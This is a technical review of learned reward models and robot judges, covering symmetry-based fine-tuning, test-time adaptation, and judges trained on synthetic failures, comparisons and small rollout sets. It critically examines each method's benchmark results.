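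The last column is less impressive than it looks. At three to five seconds each, 13,516 comparisons would take a person 11 to 19 hours, but a script did the labelling, using the true reward. It compared consecutive images, which are nearly identical, so each label probably gave the rival method little information. The method might have needed far fewer labels with better-chosen pairs. Unlike a person, though, the script made no mistakes. Reach had the largest saving and the smallest relative improvement in EPIC distance, which also suggests that the count depends heavily on how inefficient the labelling was.

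Improving the reward this way roughly doubled the training time. ReposeCube took 63 hours instead of 29 on two A100 GPUs. An alternative that takes less compute is to keep the model unchanged and average its scores over the mirrored or rotated views, much as averaging over both image orders reduces order bias. SAFT did better than this in the researchers' tests. Averaging evens out the scores of equivalent views but does not push different states apart.

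### How good the base model has to be

A major limitation of the main results is that they start from an adapter already trained to predict the true reward. Before SAFT began, the researchers gave the adapter between 100 updates (for MountainCar) and 4,320 (for ReposeCube), stopping when the resulting policy could roughly solve the task. The unadapted model in the comparison had the same preparation, so the comparison is fair, and SAFT received no true rewards afterwards. But someone with a new task and no reward formula could not prepare a model this way.

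The researchers defend the preparation as a stand-in for better embedding models that let them vary the base model's quality smoothly and see where SAFT helps. The worse the base model was, the more SAFT improved on it, up to a point. For most of the tasks, they found a range of base-model quality where the base model alone failed and SAFT made the policy succeed. Below that range, SAFT failed too. The formulas would predict this failure, since neither loss contains any information about which states are better.

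Results without the preparation are more relevant to a new user. The researchers ran the same embedding model, as publicly released, on all four tasks, with three seeds for ReposeCube and five for each of the others. On CartPole, the policy learned only with SAFT. The paper describes no other clear case where SAFT made a failing policy learn, and CartPole is the simplest control problem of the four, with an exact symmetry and an unambiguous contrasting image.

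Both SAFT losses also improved on the base model and on goal-baseline regularization with two other embedding models of similar size, SigLIP2 and MetaCLIP. However, these tests covered only CartPole, with two seeds, and both models had been through the same preparation on the true reward. When the base model was instead prepared with preference labels, SAFT still helped, but less, perhaps because this preparation was longer and produced a stronger base model. The most realistic way to use SAFT may be to train on a few trusted labels first, then apply structural training.

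### Are the errors structural or semantic?

The researchers conclude from these results that many reward failures come from "structural brittleness" rather than from misunderstanding the task. A structural error is an inconsistency, such as scoring a pole leaning left differently from one leaning right. A semantic error is a failure to match the words to the right scene, such as rewarding the wrong drawer. The distinction matters because structural errors can be fixed without anyone saying what good behaviour looks like.

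The untuned CartPole run supports this view. SAFT gave the model no new information about what "upright" means, yet it enabled a previously failing policy to learn. The main experiments are weaker evidence because training on the true reward had probably already removed many of the semantic errors, so the errors left for SAFT to correct were likely structural.

*MARVL* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an independent study on Meta-World, found both structural and semantic errors in CLIP. It plotted the CLIP vectors of images from five tasks, each seen from three camera angles, and the vectors grouped by camera angle instead of by task. This is a structural error, since moving the camera does not change how far a drawer is open. When the study compared the images with the five task instructions, the correct pairings were barely distinguishable from the wrong ones, which is a semantic error.

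MARVL also addresses the camera problem by using structure instead of preference labels. It uses 500 images of Meta-World scenes from several angles to train one encoder to represent the scene and another to represent the viewpoint. A decoder must then combine the scene from one image with the viewpoint from another to produce the correct picture, which is possible only if the two encoders keep their information separate. After this training, the scene vectors group by task. MARVL also splits each task into subtasks with their own descriptions and goal images, and adds its reward to the sparse success signal.

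The structural explanation does not account for the wrong-drawer errors in Robometer. A reward can be smooth and score equivalent views equally, yet still rank the upper drawer higher when the instruction names the middle one. SAFT could only make such a wrong ranking more consistent.

### VITA and updates at every frame

SAFT's reward still depends on one image at a time, so a half-open drawer gets the same reward whether it is opening or closing. *VITA* (Ziakas and Russo, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) addresses this by updating part of the model at every frame, so that its weights retain some information about earlier frames.

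VITA keeps CLIP frozen and joins its image vector and text vector into one longer vector $z_t$. A small network $f$ with weights $\theta$, the adaptation module, processes this vector. At each frame, the program does the following:

1. It multiplies $z_t$ by two matrices, $P_K$ and $P_V$, to make two different views of the same vector.
2. It measures how well the module can predict one view from the other:

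$$\ell_{\text{self}} = \big\lVert f(P_K z_t;\,\theta_{t-1}) - P_V z_t \big\rVert^2$$

3. It changes the module's weights by one gradient step, $\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\nabla\ell_{\text{self}}$, with a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.1.
4. It passes a third view, $P_Q z_t$, through the updated module, and a small frozen network turns the output into a progress score.

Suppose a module multiplies its input by a single weight $\theta$. If $\theta$ is 0.20, the input is 1 and the target is 0.5, the gradient is −0.6 and the weight rises to 0.26. If the next frame is identical, the weight rises again, to 0.308. The same image can therefore receive different scores depending on the frames before it. This is how VITA could distinguish an opening drawer from a closing one. The weights can also change when the scene doesn't, which gives the model a way to count frames.

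Predicting one view of a vector from another helps VITA estimate progress because of earlier training, in which the program adjusts the matrices and the starting weights $\theta_0$ so that scores after each update are as accurate as possible. This is meta-learning, because the program learns what kind of update will be useful. As targets for the scores, Ziakas and Russo labelled each frame of 2,986 successful pick-and-place demonstrations with the fraction of time elapsed. The demonstrations came from BridgeData V2, a collection of real robot recordings. VITA therefore requires no labels for a new task, but it inherits from its training labels the assumption that progress keeps pace with time, which Nie and colleagues criticise.

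To discourage the model from relying on time alone, the researchers trained it on eight-frame clips. From each demonstration, they chose the eight clips that differed most from the rest, so that long stretches of near-identical frames would not dominate.

### What the VITA tests measured

All the training recordings came from one robot in four toy-kitchen layouts. Ziakas and Russo tested VITA on ten sets of successful recordings, nine of which involved a new setting, robot or type of task, such as folding cloth. VITA's value-order correlation, calculated here from ranks, was 0.78 on the familiar set and between 0.49 and 0.82 on the other nine. Plain CLIP similarity never exceeded 0.11. GVL, the frame-shuffling method, scored between 0.16 and 0.37 with Gemini 1.5 Pro and no example.

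That Gemini model dates from 2024, so the gap may no longer exist. *RoboValue* tested current general-purpose models in October 2026. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 89.97 for tracking progress over time, while the embedding model LIV scored 5.73. The comparison did not include VITA.

A more telling comparison is with an ordinary recurrent network, which carries its memory in changing activations while its weights stay fixed. Trained on the same CLIP vectors, it scored lower than VITA on six of the ten sets, but its average over all ten was 0.692 and VITA's was 0.689, so storing memory in weights brought no overall advantage on this measure. Memory itself clearly mattered, since resetting VITA's module at every frame lowered its correlation in the familiar setting from 0.78 to 0.19.

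Value-order correlation also cannot show whether the memory holds more than a count of frames. A test in *RoboValue* would help. It plays a successful recording forwards and then backwards, so the score should rise and then fall. A frame counter's score would keep rising, so it would get 1 for the forward half and −1 for the reverse, averaging 0.

Ziakas and Russo tested VITA on worse behaviour, using five sets of recordings from a heavily randomised controller. VITA's average correlation was higher for the expert recordings than for any of these sets, while the recurrent network's was higher for the expert recordings in four of the five comparisons. VITA did much worse when it was trained on every piece of each demonstration instead of only the most varied pieces, which suggests that the time shortcut is a real danger. But the test compares averages over whole sets and gives only five yes-or-no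 results, so it does not show that a failed attempt would end with a low reward.

The policy experiment used ten Meta-World tasks, with 20 demonstrations of each from scripted experts. VITA, which had not been trained on simulated images, scored the frames. A policy then learned from the stored data without acting in the simulator. Over ten seeds, the average return was 0.815 with VITA's rewards and 0.779 with Meta-World's hand-written dense reward. The 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.785 to 0.838 and 0.750 to 0.804).

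Surprisingly, a model trained on real kitchens worked in a simulator. However, all the other CLIP-based rewards, including the similarity score that could barely order frames, led to returns between 0.746 and 0.785. This is probably because every stored trajectory came from an expert. A policy that mostly copies such data will do fairly well under almost any reward, and it has no chance to find and exploit false positives. SAFT's experiments were harder in this respect because the policies acted on their own and could exploit errors in the reward.

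### What each method assumes

The two methods both change an embedding model without labels for the new task, but they rely on different knowledge:

| | SAFT with CAL | SAFT with RLR | VITA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people provide | Equivalent views and contrasting images | The exact state and a window length | Successful demonstrations of other tasks |
| What has to be true | The equivalent views deserve equal reward | Distance between states matches difference in reward | Progress rises steadily with time in the demonstrations |
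| Where the direction of progress comes from | The base model | The base model | The demonstrations |
| When the weights change | After each batch of experience | After each batch of experience | At every frame |
| How long a change lasts | The rest of training | The rest of training | One trajectory |

On a real robot, CAL is probably the easier half of SAFT to use, because it needs only images. RLR needs an accurate state, and in a complicated scene most of the numbers in that state may be irrelevant to the task. But even CAL can be awkward to apply within a single task. In an example from the SAFT paper, a robot can grasp an object from any angle but must place it in one particular position. Rotated views should earn equal reward during the grasp but different rewards during the placement, so the program would have to detect which stage the robot had reached.

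VITA doesn't require someone to choose a symmetry for each task, but its updates need careful tuning. With one gradient step per frame, the correlation on validation data was 0.78 at a learning rate of 0.1, 0.45 at 0.01 and 0.30 at 1. Ziakas and Russo also warn that changing a model's weights at every step may be unsafe on a working robot, and that long or highly variable tasks remain difficult. VITA's correlation was lowest, at 0.49, on sweeping, the long task in their tests.

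## Training general robot judges on scored and compared episodes

VITA learned to judge progress from 2,986 recordings of robots succeeding, and most other robot data also consists mainly of successes. Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million recordings from 22 kinds of real robot, consists of successful demonstrations by people or expert policies. Almost all such recordings would get the top score, so a judge trained to score them could learn to give that score to everything. But a policy in training fails often, so its judge needs to recognise failures from the start.

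Two general judges released in 2026 address this shortage. RoboReward (January) turns successes into failures with known scores. Robometer (March) also gathers real, unscored failures and trains its model to compare them with better attempts.

### Making failures out of successes

RoboReward scores an episode by how the scene looks at the end. Lee and colleagues use five levels, because people can apply these more consistently than a continuous scale:

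| Score | Final state |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing relevant to the task has changed |
| 2 | A small change towards the goal, but not enough |
| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements are unmet |
| 4 | One minor requirement is unmet |
| 5 | Every requirement is met |

Every successful demonstration gets a 5. To get lower scores from the same recordings, the researchers either kept the video and changed the instruction, or kept the instruction and cut the video short:

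1. A small language model corrects the spelling and grammar of the original instruction.
2. GPT-5 mini receives one frame per second of the video. It describes the scene, what the robot does and how things stand at the end.
3. GPT-5 mini plans four new tasks for which the same video would deserve a 1, 2, 3 and 4.
4. The small language model writes these as instructions, one at a time.
5. GPT-5 mini checks the instructions and scores against the video. If they are inconsistent, the program tries again.
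6. Separately, the program cuts the video off at several fixed points and keeps the original instruction. GPT-5 mini checks the scores of these clips too.

For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot on the stove shows partial success at putting the pepper on a shelf, because the robot did move the pepper, but no success at cleaning the pot. A video of a robot opening the middle drawer could serve as an example of failing to open the upper one. Such an example might prevent wrong-drawer errors, but the program produces it only if GPT-5 mini generates that task.

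Cutting a video short has the same weakness as Demo2Reward's clips, because the robot is always partway through doing the right thing. To include real failures, the researchers added RoboArena, a set of policy evaluations on real robot arms in which people scored each attempt from 0 to 100. It supplies 7,337 of the 45,072 training examples, or about 16%.

The procedure is too slow to use as a reward during training, so Lee and colleagues trained smaller models to reproduce its scores in a single step. They started from the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, froze the image encoder and trained the rest. RoboReward therefore partly imitates GPT-5 mini's judgement, with RoboArena's human scores as a corrective.

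### The benchmark and its scores

RoboRewardBench contains 2,831 episodes from 14 kinds of robot, and none of its task descriptions appear in the training data. One person checked each episode's score against the video, and the researchers discarded the episodes where the score seemed wrong. They tested 22 models in all. The table gives the mean absolute error for eight of them:

| Model | All datasets | RoboArena only |
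|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, untuned | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B, untuned | 1.032 | 0.929 |

Training reduced the error by 25% for the 8B model and 18% for the 4B model. On RoboArena, where the failures are real, the reductions were 9% and 13%, respectively. The general-purpose models in this ranking date from 2025, and much stronger ones have come out since, so the ranking doesn't establish whether RoboReward still beats the best of them.

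The overall figure is an average over 23 datasets, each weighted equally. RoboArena supplies 1,000 of the episodes, more than a third, but has the same weight as a dataset of 19 episodes from a wheelchair-mounted arm.

GPT-5 mini's second place is also somewhat suspect, since it did better than both GPT-5 and the later GPT-5.2, which scored 0.887. GPT-5 mini helped create and filter the examples, and the people checking them saw its explanation next to each video, so examples it got right were probably more likely to be kept. On RoboArena, where people gave the original scores, even the untuned Qwen3-VL 8B did slightly better than GPT-5 mini.

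A judge can be accurate on average and still do very poorly on a particular robot. GPT-5's error ranged from 0.283 on one dataset to 1.366 on another. RoboReward 8B had an error of 1.394 on a two-armed robot handling towels, worse than the 1.2 expected from always answering 3. Anyone using such a judge on a new robot should first test it on a few dozen scored episodes from that robot.

Some of the mistakes are basic. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a real arm failed to grasp a drawer's handle and the drawer stayed shut, but Google's robotics model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, gave the attempt 5 out of 5. In the model's description of the video, the gripper closed around the handle and dragged the box along. In another example, the robot opened the drawer, but the model gave it a 2, and its description ended with the gripper about to grasp the handle. Lee and colleagues suggest that in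 cases like the closed drawer, the model relies on what usually happens instead of what the video shows.

### What the artificial failures contribute

To see which training examples mattered, Lee and colleagues retrained the 4B model without some of them:

| Training data | All datasets | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without the shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
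| Without shortened videos or changed instructions | 1.450 | 0.797 |
| No training | 1.032 | 0.929 |

Training without any artificial failures made the model much worse, probably because it learned that every recording outside RoboArena deserves a 5. Changing the instructions removed most of this damage, but training improved on the untuned model only when it also included the shortened videos.

These results may overstate how useful the artificial failures are, because most of the benchmark's failures were made the same way. A model can lower its error partly by learning what an edited example looks like. On RoboArena's real failures, the artificial ones made almost no difference, but that comparison isn't decisive because the model had already trained on thousands of RoboArena episodes from the same type of robot. A better test would use real failures on robots and in scenes the judge has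 never seen, which is closer to how Robometer was evaluated.

### Why a comparison needs no score

Elapsed time is a poor progress label for a failed attempt, such as one where a robot drops a cup on its way to a shelf. A correct label would have to rise as the cup nears the shelf and fall when the robot drops it, and someone would have to add these labels to every failure. It is easier to compare the failure with a recording of a robot putting the cup on the shelf. The successful attempt is obviously better, so the comparison only requires knowing which attempt failed, and many datasets already record this.

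Liang and colleagues used this idea to train Robometer on RBM-1M, a dataset of 1,059,370 recordings from 21 kinds of robot, plus videos of people in kitchens. About 140,000 of the recordings come from collections that mix successes and failures. Nearly three-quarters of those are from simulators, so recordings of real robots failing are still scarce.

Comparisons also let researchers use some successful recordings whose progress is hard to label. Many recordings continue after the robot has finished, while the operator reaches for the stop button, which makes progress labels based on time inaccurate. For most sources, the researchers watched ten recordings, estimated when the task was usually complete and set progress to 1 from that point on. In some collections, including one with 108,118 recordings of a two-armed mobile robot, the endings varied too much for this, so the researchers used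 those collections only for comparisons.

### Robometer's three outputs

Robometer starts from Qwen3-VL-4B and takes an instruction and one or two videos. During training it always receives two, each cut down to eight frames so that the model can't just prefer the longer one. A trainable marker follows every frame of the first video, and small added networks turn the model's internal vector at that marker into a progress score and a probability of success. Both depend only on the frames before the marker, not on how the video ends. Another marker after the second video has access to the instruction and both full videos, and is used to predict which video is preferred.

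The training loss is the sum of three parts:

$$L = L_{\text{pref}} + L_{\text{prog}} + L_{\text{succ}}$$

*The preference loss* is $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability the model gives to the better video.

*The progress loss* divides the range from 0 to 1 into ten bins, and the model gives each bin a probability $\hat p_{t,i}$. In a successful video of $T$ frames, the target for frame $t$ is $t/T$, which the program splits between the two nearest bins as weights $q_{t,i}$:

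$$L_{\text{prog}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{10} q_{t,i}\ln \hat p_{t,i}$$

Halfway through a video the target is 0.5, so the bins centred on 0.45 and 0.55 each get a weight of 0.5. The program computes a single score by averaging the bin centres, weighted by the model's probabilities. If the model gives these two bins probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75, the score is 0.525.

*The success loss* trains the model to predict whether the task is complete in each frame. It gives finished frames extra weight because unfinished ones far outnumber them. It leaves out frames just before completion, which are often ambiguous even to a person.

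When Robometer supplies rewards, it takes one video as input and uses only the progress and success outputs. The preference loss therefore improves the reward only through the weights that all three outputs share. Liang and colleagues also tried a Bradley–Terry loss, for which the model scores each video separately. With this loss, Kendall's tau on unfamiliar scenes was 0.325, compared with 0.643 for the version that processes both videos together. In their view, a model can detect differences more easily when it can compare the frames of the two videos directly.

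### Where the comparisons come from

The program creates the pairs during training, in three ways:

- *Better and worse attempts.* Both videos show attempts at the same task, but one succeeded and the other failed, or people gave them different scores. An unscored failure contributes to the preference loss and has no progress target.
- *Right and wrong tasks.* The program takes videos of two different tasks and shows the model the instruction for one of them. The video that matches is better, and the progress target for the other is 0 throughout. Half of these pairs come from a single dataset, so the model can't always tell the videos apart by the look of the laboratory.
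- *Rewound videos.* The program takes part of a successful video and makes a worse version that runs backwards, either entirely or after a certain point. In the second case, a drawer appears to open and then close again, and the progress target rises and then falls.

Rewinding works for any successful recording and needs no labels, but it can't reproduce every setback. For example, a reversed video of a robot lifting a cup shows the robot carefully lowering the cup to the table, which looks different from dropping it.

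Training took about two days on four H200 GPUs, with 6,500 updates on batches of 64. If each item in a batch was one pair, the model saw at most 832,000 videos, fewer than the dataset contains. The dataset's variety probably matters more than its size, and the researchers say they chose recordings for diversity over quantity.

### Ordering attempts in unfamiliar scenes

For the main test, Liang and colleagues went to three universities and recorded new attempts that succeeded, partly succeeded or failed. None of the judges had trained on these recordings. The paper gives their number as 976 in the text, but the counts in its table of datasets add up to 571.

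| Judge | Training data | Value-order correlation | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPReward | None for this purpose | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| GVL with GPT-5 mini | None for this purpose | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0 | Its own, about 100,000 recordings | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| RoboReward 8B | RoboReward's | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| RoboReward 4B | RoboReward's | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Robometer | RoboReward's | 0.93 | 0.55 |
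| Robometer | RBM-1M | 0.94 | 0.64 |

Robometer's tau is 0.64 in the table in both the preprint and Liang and colleagues' conference version, though it appears once in the text as 0.66. Without ties, a tau of 0.64 would mean that 82% of pairs were in the right order.

Robometer and RoboReward 4B have the same base model, so the row where they also share training data shows the effect of the training method alone. The training method raised tau from 0.50 to 0.55, and the larger dataset raised it further to 0.64. On two of the six sets of recordings, however, tau was higher with RoboReward's data alone.

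RoboReward's tau is low partly because it has only five possible scores. It often gives two attempts the same score, and tied pairs add nothing to tau. If it ordered 60% of pairs correctly and 10% wrongly, and tied the remaining 30%, its tau would be 0.50, even though it was right six times as often as it was wrong. The ties would still hinder learning, because equal rewards don't favor the better attempt. RoboReward was also used outside its intended setting. Liang and colleagues ran it on single frames to get a score over time, but its developers trained it on whole episodes. Robo-Dopamine had a similar handicap, because it ran without the picture of the goal that it normally receives.

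On RoboRewardBench, where models give a single score from 1 to 5, a version of Robometer trained only on RoboReward's data had an error of 0.75, lower than RoboReward 4B's 0.85 but higher than RoboReward 8B's. The advantage of training on comparisons therefore extends beyond Robometer's own test.

The researchers also compared Robometer's preference output with an RL-VLM-F-style query that asked GPT-5 mini to compare only the final images. When two attempts at the same task differed in quality, GPT-5 mini chose the better one 55.5% of the time and Robometer 82.5%. When the videos showed different tasks and the model had to pick the one that matched the instruction, GPT-5 mini was correct 65.1% of the time and Robometer 97.6%. Robometer saw the whole video, so this comparison does not show how much of the difference came from training.

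The 97.6% score seems hard to reconcile with the wrong-drawer failures that Luo and colleagues found, where Robometer barely beat chance. The likely reason is that random pairing usually compares tasks with different objects or movements, which are easy to tell apart. It seldom pairs videos that look nearly the same, such as opening the middle drawer and opening the upper one. A judge for a cabinet would probably need training pairs from that cabinet.

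### What comparisons add

Liang and colleagues trained three versions of Robometer to separate the effect of comparisons from the effect of real failures:

| Version | Value-order correlation | Kendall's tau | Success-minus-failure gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons, but no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

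(The paper's appendix gives slightly different averages for tau: 0.29, 0.51 and 0.64.)

Tau doubled while the value-order correlation hardly changed, which confirms that the correlation is a poor measure of whether a judge can recognise failure. More surprisingly, about two-thirds of the gain in tau came from rewound videos and wrong-task pairs alone, before the model had seen any real failures. On 90 simulated household tasks, by contrast, most of the gain came from adding failures. Comparisons alone raised tau from 0.63 to 0.74, and adding failures raised it to 0.92. Those failures were made by adding random noise to successful demonstrations. The test failures may have been similar, since the researchers describe using this method for all of the simulator's task collections.

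Removing one source of comparisons at a time gave similar results. Without rewound videos, tau on the unfamiliar scenes fell from 0.64 to 0.48. It fell to 0.56 without wrong-task pairs and to 0.59 without pairs of better and worse attempts. Rewinding also takes the least effort of the three, so it is a sensible first step for anyone with only successful demonstrations.

Starting from the pretrained Qwen3-VL was essential. A 500-million-parameter network trained from scratch on the same objectives had a tau of 0.01. This suggests that a million recordings are not enough to learn general judgement without pretraining, although the network was also much smaller.

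Robometer judges from a few frames spread over the whole episode, so it can miss a brief but important event in a long task. It also cannot detect contact forces or a weak grip. Its scores depend on how detailed the instruction is. In a coffee-making task, progress scores stalled or sometimes fell when the instruction was short, but rose throughout when it listed the steps.

### Preferences that change with the instruction

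*VLP* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) had earlier trained a much smaller judge in simulation, using comparisons across tasks. The judge adds a trainable network to CLIP's image and text encoders and gives each video one score for how well it follows an instruction. The Bradley–Terry formula turns two scores into a preference. Scripts supplied attempts at three levels of skill: complete, half complete and random. For example, a half-complete attempt at opening a drawer stops after the robot grasps the handle.

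VLP learns from three kinds of video pairs, each labelled against an instruction. When both videos and the instruction belong to the same task, the more skilful attempt is labelled better. When the videos come from different tasks, the one that matches the instruction is labelled better. When both videos show one task and the instruction describes another, the pair is labelled a tie. These ties make the model less likely to reward a movement merely because it looks competent.

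The rule for videos of different tasks ranks random flailing in front of a drawer above an expert closing a door when the instruction is to open the drawer. A model can satisfy that rule by recognising the scene without judging what the robot did. Robometer avoids this by using a successful recording as the video that matches the instruction.

Liu and colleagues trained VLP on 45 Meta-World tasks and tested it on the other five, where its labels matched those from the simulator's true reward 97.4% of the time. This is impressive for unseen tasks, but the simulated scenes look alike, and attempts that differ by a whole stage of the task are easier to compare than nearly identical ones.

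The researchers then trained policies from stored data using 100 labels per task. Policies trained with a method that first fits a reward model averaged 71.0% success with VLP's labels and 62.9% with the simulator's. Two methods that need no reward model also did better on average with VLP's labels, by 2.3 and 5.8 percentage points. On two of the five tasks, the labels and results were identical. The largest difference was on pressing a button, where only 7% of the labels disagreed but success rose from 72.6% with the simulator's labels to 90.1% with VLP's. Liu and colleagues suspect that the simulator's reward doesn't represent that task well. With so few labels, chance could also have contributed.

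VLP apparently ignores the colour named in an instruction. In a test of different wordings, its accuracy was 97.0% whether the instruction gave an object's correct colour or the wrong one. The paper presents this as a strength, but it is a weakness. It is harmless when the scene contains one drawer, but it would be a serious fault if the robot had to open the red drawer and not the blue one.

### Separate judges for comparison, progress and completion

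Robometer produces its three outputs with one model, whereas *Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) trains three separate judges from Qwen3-VL-8B. The contrastive judge compares the current image with an earlier one, the progress judge gives a score from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and the completion judge decides whether the robot has finished. The judges were trained on eleven evenly spaced frames from each episode, drawn from 24 sources, with elapsed time as the label. They therefore learned mainly from successful episodes or demonstrations, without Robometer's collection of failures.

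Training improved the judges' accuracy only a little. Kendall's tau for the contrastive judge rose from 0.257 to 0.296, and the completion judge's accuracy went from 69.23% to 69.38%. The progress judge's mean absolute error fell from 0.378 to 0.302, but if all eleven labels were equally common in the test, always answering 0.5 would have given a lower error of 0.273. The progress judge did better on the simulated rollouts that mattered for training, where its AUROC against the simulator's own signals was 0.874 or higher. Evidently a judge can help separate good states from bad ones even if it places frames in time poorly.

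Wu and colleagues then used the judges to improve a policy on ManiSkill3, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. The policy had already learned from demonstrations and succeeded 55.6% of the time. Further training on the simulator's own reward raised this to 60.7%. The judges produced these success rates:

| Judge | Untuned Qwen3-VL | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | 54.4% | 58.9% |
| Completion | 57.6% | 57.0% |
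| Contrastive | 53.3% | 56.6% |

Under the same conditions, Robometer reached 57.4%, RoboReward 8B 53.4% and TOPReward 51.1%. Most of these gaps are small, and each figure comes from five evaluations of a single trained policy, so another training run could easily change the order.

Summing the three trained judges' outputs gave 55.3%, worse than any of them alone and no better than skipping the extra training. The outputs differ in scale and meaning, so one may dominate a simple sum. Wu and colleagues cite VLM-AR3L, a judge from July 2026 that instead learns absolute and relative rewards jointly. They also cite DenseReward, from the same month, which creates artificial failures for training.

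The contrastive judge is also slow to use. It writes a short explanation before answering and takes about 7 seconds per query, compared with 0.36 seconds for the progress judge. To save time, the program queried the judge only once every ten steps and reused the answer in between. Querying it every five steps did not consistently help.

On real robots, Wu and colleagues used the progress judge to select training data. They collected 60 rollouts per task from an existing policy and scored about ten frames from each. The program repeated the best rollouts in the training set, cut the fairly good ones off soon after their highest point and discarded the rest. The policy then learned to imitate what remained. The table shows successes out of 60 attempts:

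| Task | Original policy | Selected by untuned Qwen3-VL | Selected by the trained judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a toy giraffe in a bowl | 23 | 27 | 34 |
| Stacking a can on a cube | 26 | 19 | 33 |
| Opening a drawer | 28 | 11 | 37 |
| Pulling a tissue from a box | 5 | 57 | 53 |

Training the judge made a much clearer difference here than in simulation. On the drawer task, imitating the untuned model's choices cut the success rate by more than half, presumably because it selected failed rollouts. Imitating the trained judge's choices raised the rate from 47% to 62%. The untuned model was good enough on the tissue task, but there was no way to know in advance which tasks it could judge well enough.

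## Fine-tuning a generative judge on a small set of task rollouts

A general robot judge is trained on tens of thousands of recordings or more, but someone who wants one robot to do one task can usually record only a few dozen or a few hundred attempts. That is far too few to teach a model what a gripper or a drawer is, but a pretrained model can already recognize these objects, and a small set of recordings may be enough to train it to identify which details decide the task's outcome. ROVED did something similar for an embedding model by training two small networks on top of it. Fine-tuning a generative judge usually changes the language model itself, either through a LoRA adapter or by updating all the weights.

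A typical procedure looks like this:

1. The current policy attempts the task several times from each of a number of starting positions. A person or the simulator marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
2. The researchers set some starting positions aside for testing. If they split the data by frame instead, nearly identical neighbouring frames would end up in both the training and the test data, and the judge would look better than it is.
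3. A program turns the other recordings into training examples. These can be pairs of images with the better one marked, single frames with a progress score, or whole videos with a yes-or-no answer.
4. The model trains on these examples for a few hundred to a few thousand steps.
5. The researchers measure its accuracy on the attempts they set aside. If it accepts too many failures, they can raise the threshold for calling an attempt a success.

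### Learning what a near miss looks like

A gripper that is one millimetre out of place can look almost right and still miss the object. Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff*, trained a judge on differences of this size. It looks at two camera images and answers which one shows more progress. The training pairs follow two rules:

- *Within a successful attempt*, the later image is better. The two images are only 4, 8, 12 or 16 steps apart, so they differ very little.
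- *Between a success and a failure from the same starting position*, the image from the success is better than the image from the failure at the same step.

These rules need only one label per attempt and produce many pairs. For pushing a bowl onto a mat, 30 successful and 11 failed recordings gave 14,376 pairs within successes and 1,446 pairs of a success with a failure. But the pairs overlap heavily, so they contain much less information than the same number of independent pairs would. Like FuRL's similar rule, the second rule ranks early images that are nearly identical, and it treats a failed attempt as worse from the start even if the attempt was ahead until it dropped the object.

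The researchers updated all the weights of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model. The paper gives its size as 7 billion parameters in one place and 3 billion in another. They tested the judge on pairs, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The pairs came from eight simulated tasks in RoboCasa, such as moving an object from the counter to the sink, and eight real tasks in a collection called LBM, such as slicing an apple.

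| Judge | RoboCasa | LBM |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3, untuned | 54.7% | 55.4% |
| ProgressLM, which gives each image a progress score | 61.0% | 61.5% |
| ROVER, which prompts a model to split the task into subtasks | 72.1% | 62.9% |
| Tuned on successes only | 88.6% | not reported |
| Tuned on successes and failures | 93.6% | 90.0% |

For each LBM task, the judge learned from 80 to 120 attempts, made by two or three policies from each of 40 starting positions, and was tested on ten other positions. The RoboCasa test had about 5,000 pairs, but they came from only seven successful and seven failed attempts, apparently for each task, so the RoboCasa figure is weaker evidence than the number of pairs suggests.

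Adding failed rollouts to the training data raised average accuracy by only five points because most pairs come from within successful rollouts. On pairs that compare a success with a failure, leaving failures out of training lowered accuracy by 26%. Some of what the judge learned carried over to six tasks it had never trained on, where its accuracy was 74.0%, compared with 59.1% for ProgressLM and 53.3% for ROVER. About a quarter of its answers on these tasks were still wrong, so a new task would probably need its own recordings.

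### Choosing among imagined actions

Sudhakar and colleagues used the judge to guide a policy without retraining it. The policy had learned by imitating demonstrations, and it can propose different actions for the same scene. At each decision, the system does the following:

1. The policy proposes 100 short sequences of actions, and the program keeps five that differ as much as possible.
2. A video model predicts what the scene will look like after each of the five.
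3. The judge compares the predicted images in all ten possible pairs.
4. The robot carries out the first 16 actions of the sequence that won the most comparisons, and the process starts again.

The real tasks used a single robot arm, with 50 trials each:

| Task | Policy alone | With the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking a cup on a block | 23 successes | 32 successes |
| Picking up a Lego brick | 11 successes | 16 successes |
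| Putting a Lego brick in a bowl among other objects | 6 successes | 8 successes |
| Pushing a bowl onto a mat | 0.140 overlap | 0.321 overlap |

The paper's headline gain of 11% on real tasks is the average, in percentage points, of gains of 18, 10 and 4 points on the first three tasks. It leaves out the bowl task, which has an overlap score instead of a success rate. Successes rose from 40 to 56 out of 150, a relative gain of 40%. With so few trials, the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about 0 to 21 points if the trials were independent. A judge trained only on successes barely helped the policy, which succeeded 12 times at picking up the brick and 6 times at putting it in the bowl.

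In simulation, the average success rate over 18 kitchen tasks rose from 43.6% to 49.5%, a relative gain of about 14%. The judge had trained on 250 rollouts per task from the policy it was guiding. Success rates improved on twelve tasks, fell on five and stayed the same on one. Success at closing a toaster oven rose from 35.6% to 62.3%, but success at moving an object from the sink to the counter fell from 88.8% to 75.7%.

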